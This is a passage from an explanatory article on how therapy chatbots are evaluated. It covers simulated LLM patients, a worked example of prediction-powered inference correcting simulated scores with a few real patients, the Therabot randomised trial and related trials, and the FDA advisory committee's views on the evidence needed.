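The program assembled each patient profile fact by fact from real records rather than copying one person. It also rejected some pairs of closely linked conditions, so patients with those combinations may be underrepresented, as Shawon and colleagues acknowledge. Giving the model one real person's complete set of symptoms avoids this. The part of the chatbot that chooses the drug was trained on the same health records, which may have made the test easier. GPT-4.1 played both the patient and the chatbot, and nobody has yet compared the conversations with real ones.

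The researchers tested their raters by replacing 292 facts with near misses, such as "prediabetes" for "diabetes", and asking a nurse and an annotator with a psychology degree whether the patient had stated each fact correctly. The two agreed well overall (a kappa of 0.73) but much less on the altered facts (0.30). Part of the drop occurs because kappa tends to fall when nearly all the items have the same correct answer, but the researchers also take it as a sign that raters would miss such errors in live use. Other testers could similarly plant known faults in therapy transcripts and count how many the clinicians catch.

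### Correcting simulated scores with a few real patients

Once some real patients have used the tool, researchers can use their results to correct a much larger number of simulated ones. Statisticians developed this method, called prediction-powered inference, for studies with a few measurements that are hard to get and many machine-learning predictions that are easy to produce. In a chatbot test, the ratings of simulated sessions are the predictions, and the ratings of real patients' sessions are the measurements.

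Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic has intake forms from 440 patients. The developers build an LLM patient from each form, run one session with the chatbot, and have clinicians rate it from 0 to 6. They also choose 40 of the 440 people at random to have a real session with the chatbot. The 400 simulated patients without a real counterpart average 4.0. The simulated versions of the other 40 average 4.1, but the 40 real people average only 3.2. The corrected estimate is the average of the 400 plus the average difference between real and simulated scores for the 40:

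4.0 + (3.2 − 4.1) = 3.1

The 0.9-point difference estimates the simulation gap. Because the 40 patients are a random sample, the simulator should overstate scores for the other 400 by about the same amount, so subtracting 0.9 removes the bias. A poor simulator can make the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The result is close to 3.2, the average the researchers would have reported without the simulation. It is 0.1 lower because the simulated scores suggest that the 40 were slightly easier to treat than the rest (4.1 against 4.0). The researchers hope the 400 extra sessions will reduce the margin of error.

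Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formulas that show when this happens. Let Y be a real patient's score, f the score of the simulated version, n the number of real patients and N the number of additional simulated ones. The squared standard error is

- Var(Y)/n for the real patients alone
- Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n for the corrected estimate

Var(Y − f) equals Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(Y, f). Substituting this and rearranging shows that the corrected estimate is more precise only if

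Cov(Y, f)/Var(f) > (1 + n/N)/2

The left side is the slope of a straight line fitted to the real scores against the simulated ones. The right side is 0.55 with 40 real and 400 simulated patients, and it approaches one half as the number of simulated patients grows. If real scores rise by less than about half a point for each one-point rise in simulated scores, subtracting the simulated scores adds more noise than it removes.

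The remedy is to give the simulated scores less weight. The researchers multiply them by a number λ, so that the estimate in the example becomes

3.2 + λ × (4.0 − 4.1)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate of 3.1, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulation. The best λ is the slope divided by (1 + n/N). For a slope of 0.3, the best λ is 0.27, which gives an estimate of 3.17.

The next table shows how many real patients alone would give the same precision as 40 real and 400 simulated patients together. The numbers are for the case where real and simulated scores have equal variance, so the slope equals the correlation.

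| Slope of real on simulated scores | Equivalent real patients, λ = 1 | Equivalent real patients, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 133 | 152 |

In the top row, using the simulated scores at full weight loses as much information as discarding 13 of the 40 real patients. Even with the best weight, 400 simulated sessions add only as much information as four more real patients would.

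*PPI++* (2023), which introduced this weighting, describes it as essentially never worse than using the real data alone, which is true in large samples. But researchers have to estimate λ, and with few patients the estimate can be poor. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, if the scores follow bell curves and researchers estimate λ from the same n patients, the method helps only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.16 for 40 patients.

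Bean and colleagues' study gives some idea of what to expect. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.20 to 0.33, so simulated scores would have made the estimate worse at full weight and slightly better at the best weight, as in the top row of the table. For naming the illness, the slopes were about zero or negative, so the simulation would have added almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb for planning a study is that, with many simulated cases, the number of real patients needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by about a quarter, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half.

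When two versions of a tool are compared on the same patients, the relevant correlation is between one version's simulated lead over the other and its real lead on each case. This correlation was 0.09 in Schmidgall and colleagues' study, where psychiatrists played the patients. Squaring it gives a saving of less than 1%, and with 40 patients the method would probably do slightly more harm than good.

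The method can also correct for the review gap. Y can be the fall in each real patient's PHQ-9 score instead of a rating, while f remains the clinicians' rating of the simulated session. The units don't have to match because λ converts one into the other. But ratings of simulated sessions probably correlate only weakly with real patients' recovery, since even ratings of real sessions are weak predictors of it.

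All of this assumes that the 40 patients are comparable to the 400. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists two other assumptions: the model wasn't developed on the patients used for the correction, and the information it needs is available for everyone. Comparability is likely to fail in therapy, because an ethics board may reasonably keep severely ill people out of an early test. Suppose the simulator is 0.9 points too generous for mild and moderate cases but 1.5 points too generous for severe ones, who make up a third of the clinic's patients. If none of the 40 is severely ill, the researchers will subtract 0.9 when they should subtract 1.1, and their margin of error won't account for the mistake.

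### What a trial with patients can measure

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through online advertisements and screened them for depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. Therabot users received daily prompts for four weeks and could continue without prompts for another four.

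Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waiting list. Therabot users also improved more on anxiety and eating problems. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) emphasises that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users with depression. But the waiting list improved too, so about 3.5 points of the Therabot group's 6.13-point drop can be attributed to Therabot. Tests on simulated patients can't make this correction, because an LLM patient has no illness that would change on its own.

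The trial also tested whether patients would keep using Therabot and feel an alliance with it. About 95% of the people offered it used it, for an average of six hours. They used it on an average of 24 days, with a range of one to 60. They rated the alliance similarly to people in ordinary outpatient therapy. Dartmouth reports that use went up at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night, and that people often started conversations themselves. Users treated the software almost like a friend, which the developers hadn't expected.

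Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so staff corrected roughly one reply for every 2,000 messages. Even if LLM patients wrote exactly as these people did, a test with 1,000 messages would have had only about a 40% chance of producing at least one such reply.

The comparison with a waiting list is the trial's main weakness. Participants knew whether they were being treated, which can affect how people answer questionnaires about their own mood. The trial also can't show whether Therabot's therapeutic training mattered, because any friendly chatbot might have helped. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the results to the best outpatient therapy, but no one in the trial received that. Heinz and colleagues say future trials should include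 an active comparison and in-person therapy of similar length.

The effect was also measured in volunteers who answered an advertisement, received daily reminders, and used Therabot with staff ready to intervene. People who download an app on their own may give up sooner, and there may be nobody monitoring them when they mention suicide.

Other trials show why a good result for one chatbot can't be assumed to hold for another. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials with 2,220 participants. The pooled effect on depression was −0.46 standard deviations (negative means improvement), with a confidence interval from −1.02 to 0.10. The range of effects to expect in a new trial was even wider, from −1.50 (a very large benefit) to 0.58 (noticeable harm). *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*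 found a benefit of 0.40 for depression and essentially none for anxiety (0.03). In November 2026, Shroff reported in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* that a chatbot didn't help women around the time of birth.

### Moving from simulation to supervised use

Before Therabot's trial, experts reviewed replies from earlier versions. Jacobson says that more than 90% were consistent with best practice, which gave the team the confidence to proceed. Expert review was a reasonable basis for a trial in which staff would monitor the conversations, but not for a public release, because up to one reply in ten had fallen short.

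Other tools could sensibly follow a similar path. Developers start with LLM patients, which are cheap enough to rerun after every change, and fix the faults they find. Clinicians or actors then try to make the chatbot fail in ways the personas don't cover. Next, a small number of real patients use it while a clinician watches, as in AMIE's test at the Boston clinic. These sessions give developers their first chance to measure the simulation gap and see whether simulated scores predict anything about real ones. A randomised trial follows if the sessions go well, and monitoring continues after release.

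Early tests with real users can be short. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial of Woebot, a chatbot that delivers a self-help programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 81 people to a version with generative AI and 79 to the older, rule-based version. Because the versions were otherwise the same, the researchers could isolate the effect of adding generative AI. Two weeks is too short to learn much about recovery, but it can show how people use the new version.

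Later trials need a tougher comparison than a waiting list. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Comparing the first two groups tests whether the therapeutic design helps more than a general chatbot that people can already use. A simulated test could make the same comparison first, but it might not show much difference between the chatbots if the LLM patient thanks any helpful chatbot.

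### What the FDA's advisers want to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to treat a disease. According to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices without AI. Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, which the agency doesn't review.

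In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisory committee what evidence it would want for a chatbot that treats depression, using the example of a prescription product, built on a language model, for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reports that members seemed shocked by some of the questions and were at times lost for words. The committee only gives advice, and the FDA states that its briefing paper isn't guidance, so developers can't treat the committee's advice or the paper as a list of requirements.

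FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that committee members wanted outcomes suited to the condition, including patients' own reports, and participants who resemble the product's intended users. They wanted the analysis to cover harms and false negatives, which for a therapy chatbot would include missing a sign of suicidal thinking. They thought waiting lists might not be ideal for comparison, and noted that researchers don't fully understand how engagement, adherence and symptoms relate to recovery. By these standards, the Therabot trial is a good start, but its comparison group falls short.

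The FDA also asked whether other approaches, such as benchmarking or model-based evaluation, could demonstrate a product's benefits and risks. The summary includes no recommendation on this. Tests with simulated patients could fall under either approach, so it is unclear how much weight the FDA would give them in an application. All the evidence the committee asked for comes from real people.

Members became more cautious as the examples involved less supervision. They were more comfortable with treatment for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression. They suggested that trials of a version that diagnoses and treats people without a clinician might have to show it performs as well as one with human involvement. They wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. For children and adolescents, they called for large, well-controlled trials run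 by specialists, and for separate products for each age group. Any test with LLM patients would fall far short of that standard for a chatbot like Kuhlmeier and colleagues', which is meant for people aged 14 and over.

The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by saying that it would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

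Valley News (2026) reports that Vermont passed a law in June 2026 requiring a licensed professional to check any mental health advice that AI produces before patients see it. Under such a rule, safety depends on how often the chatbot and the reviewer both miss a problem, which a test of the chatbot alone doesn't measure.

In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved studies. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, doubts that the FDA will ever approve it, because the agency is used to products that stay the same and Therabot is built to keep changing. Simulated tests suit a changing product because developers can repeat them after every update. But a correction based on 40 real patients applies to the version those patients used. If an update raises the chatbot's scores with LLM patients but not with real ones, subtracting the old 0.9 points will leave the new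 score too high.
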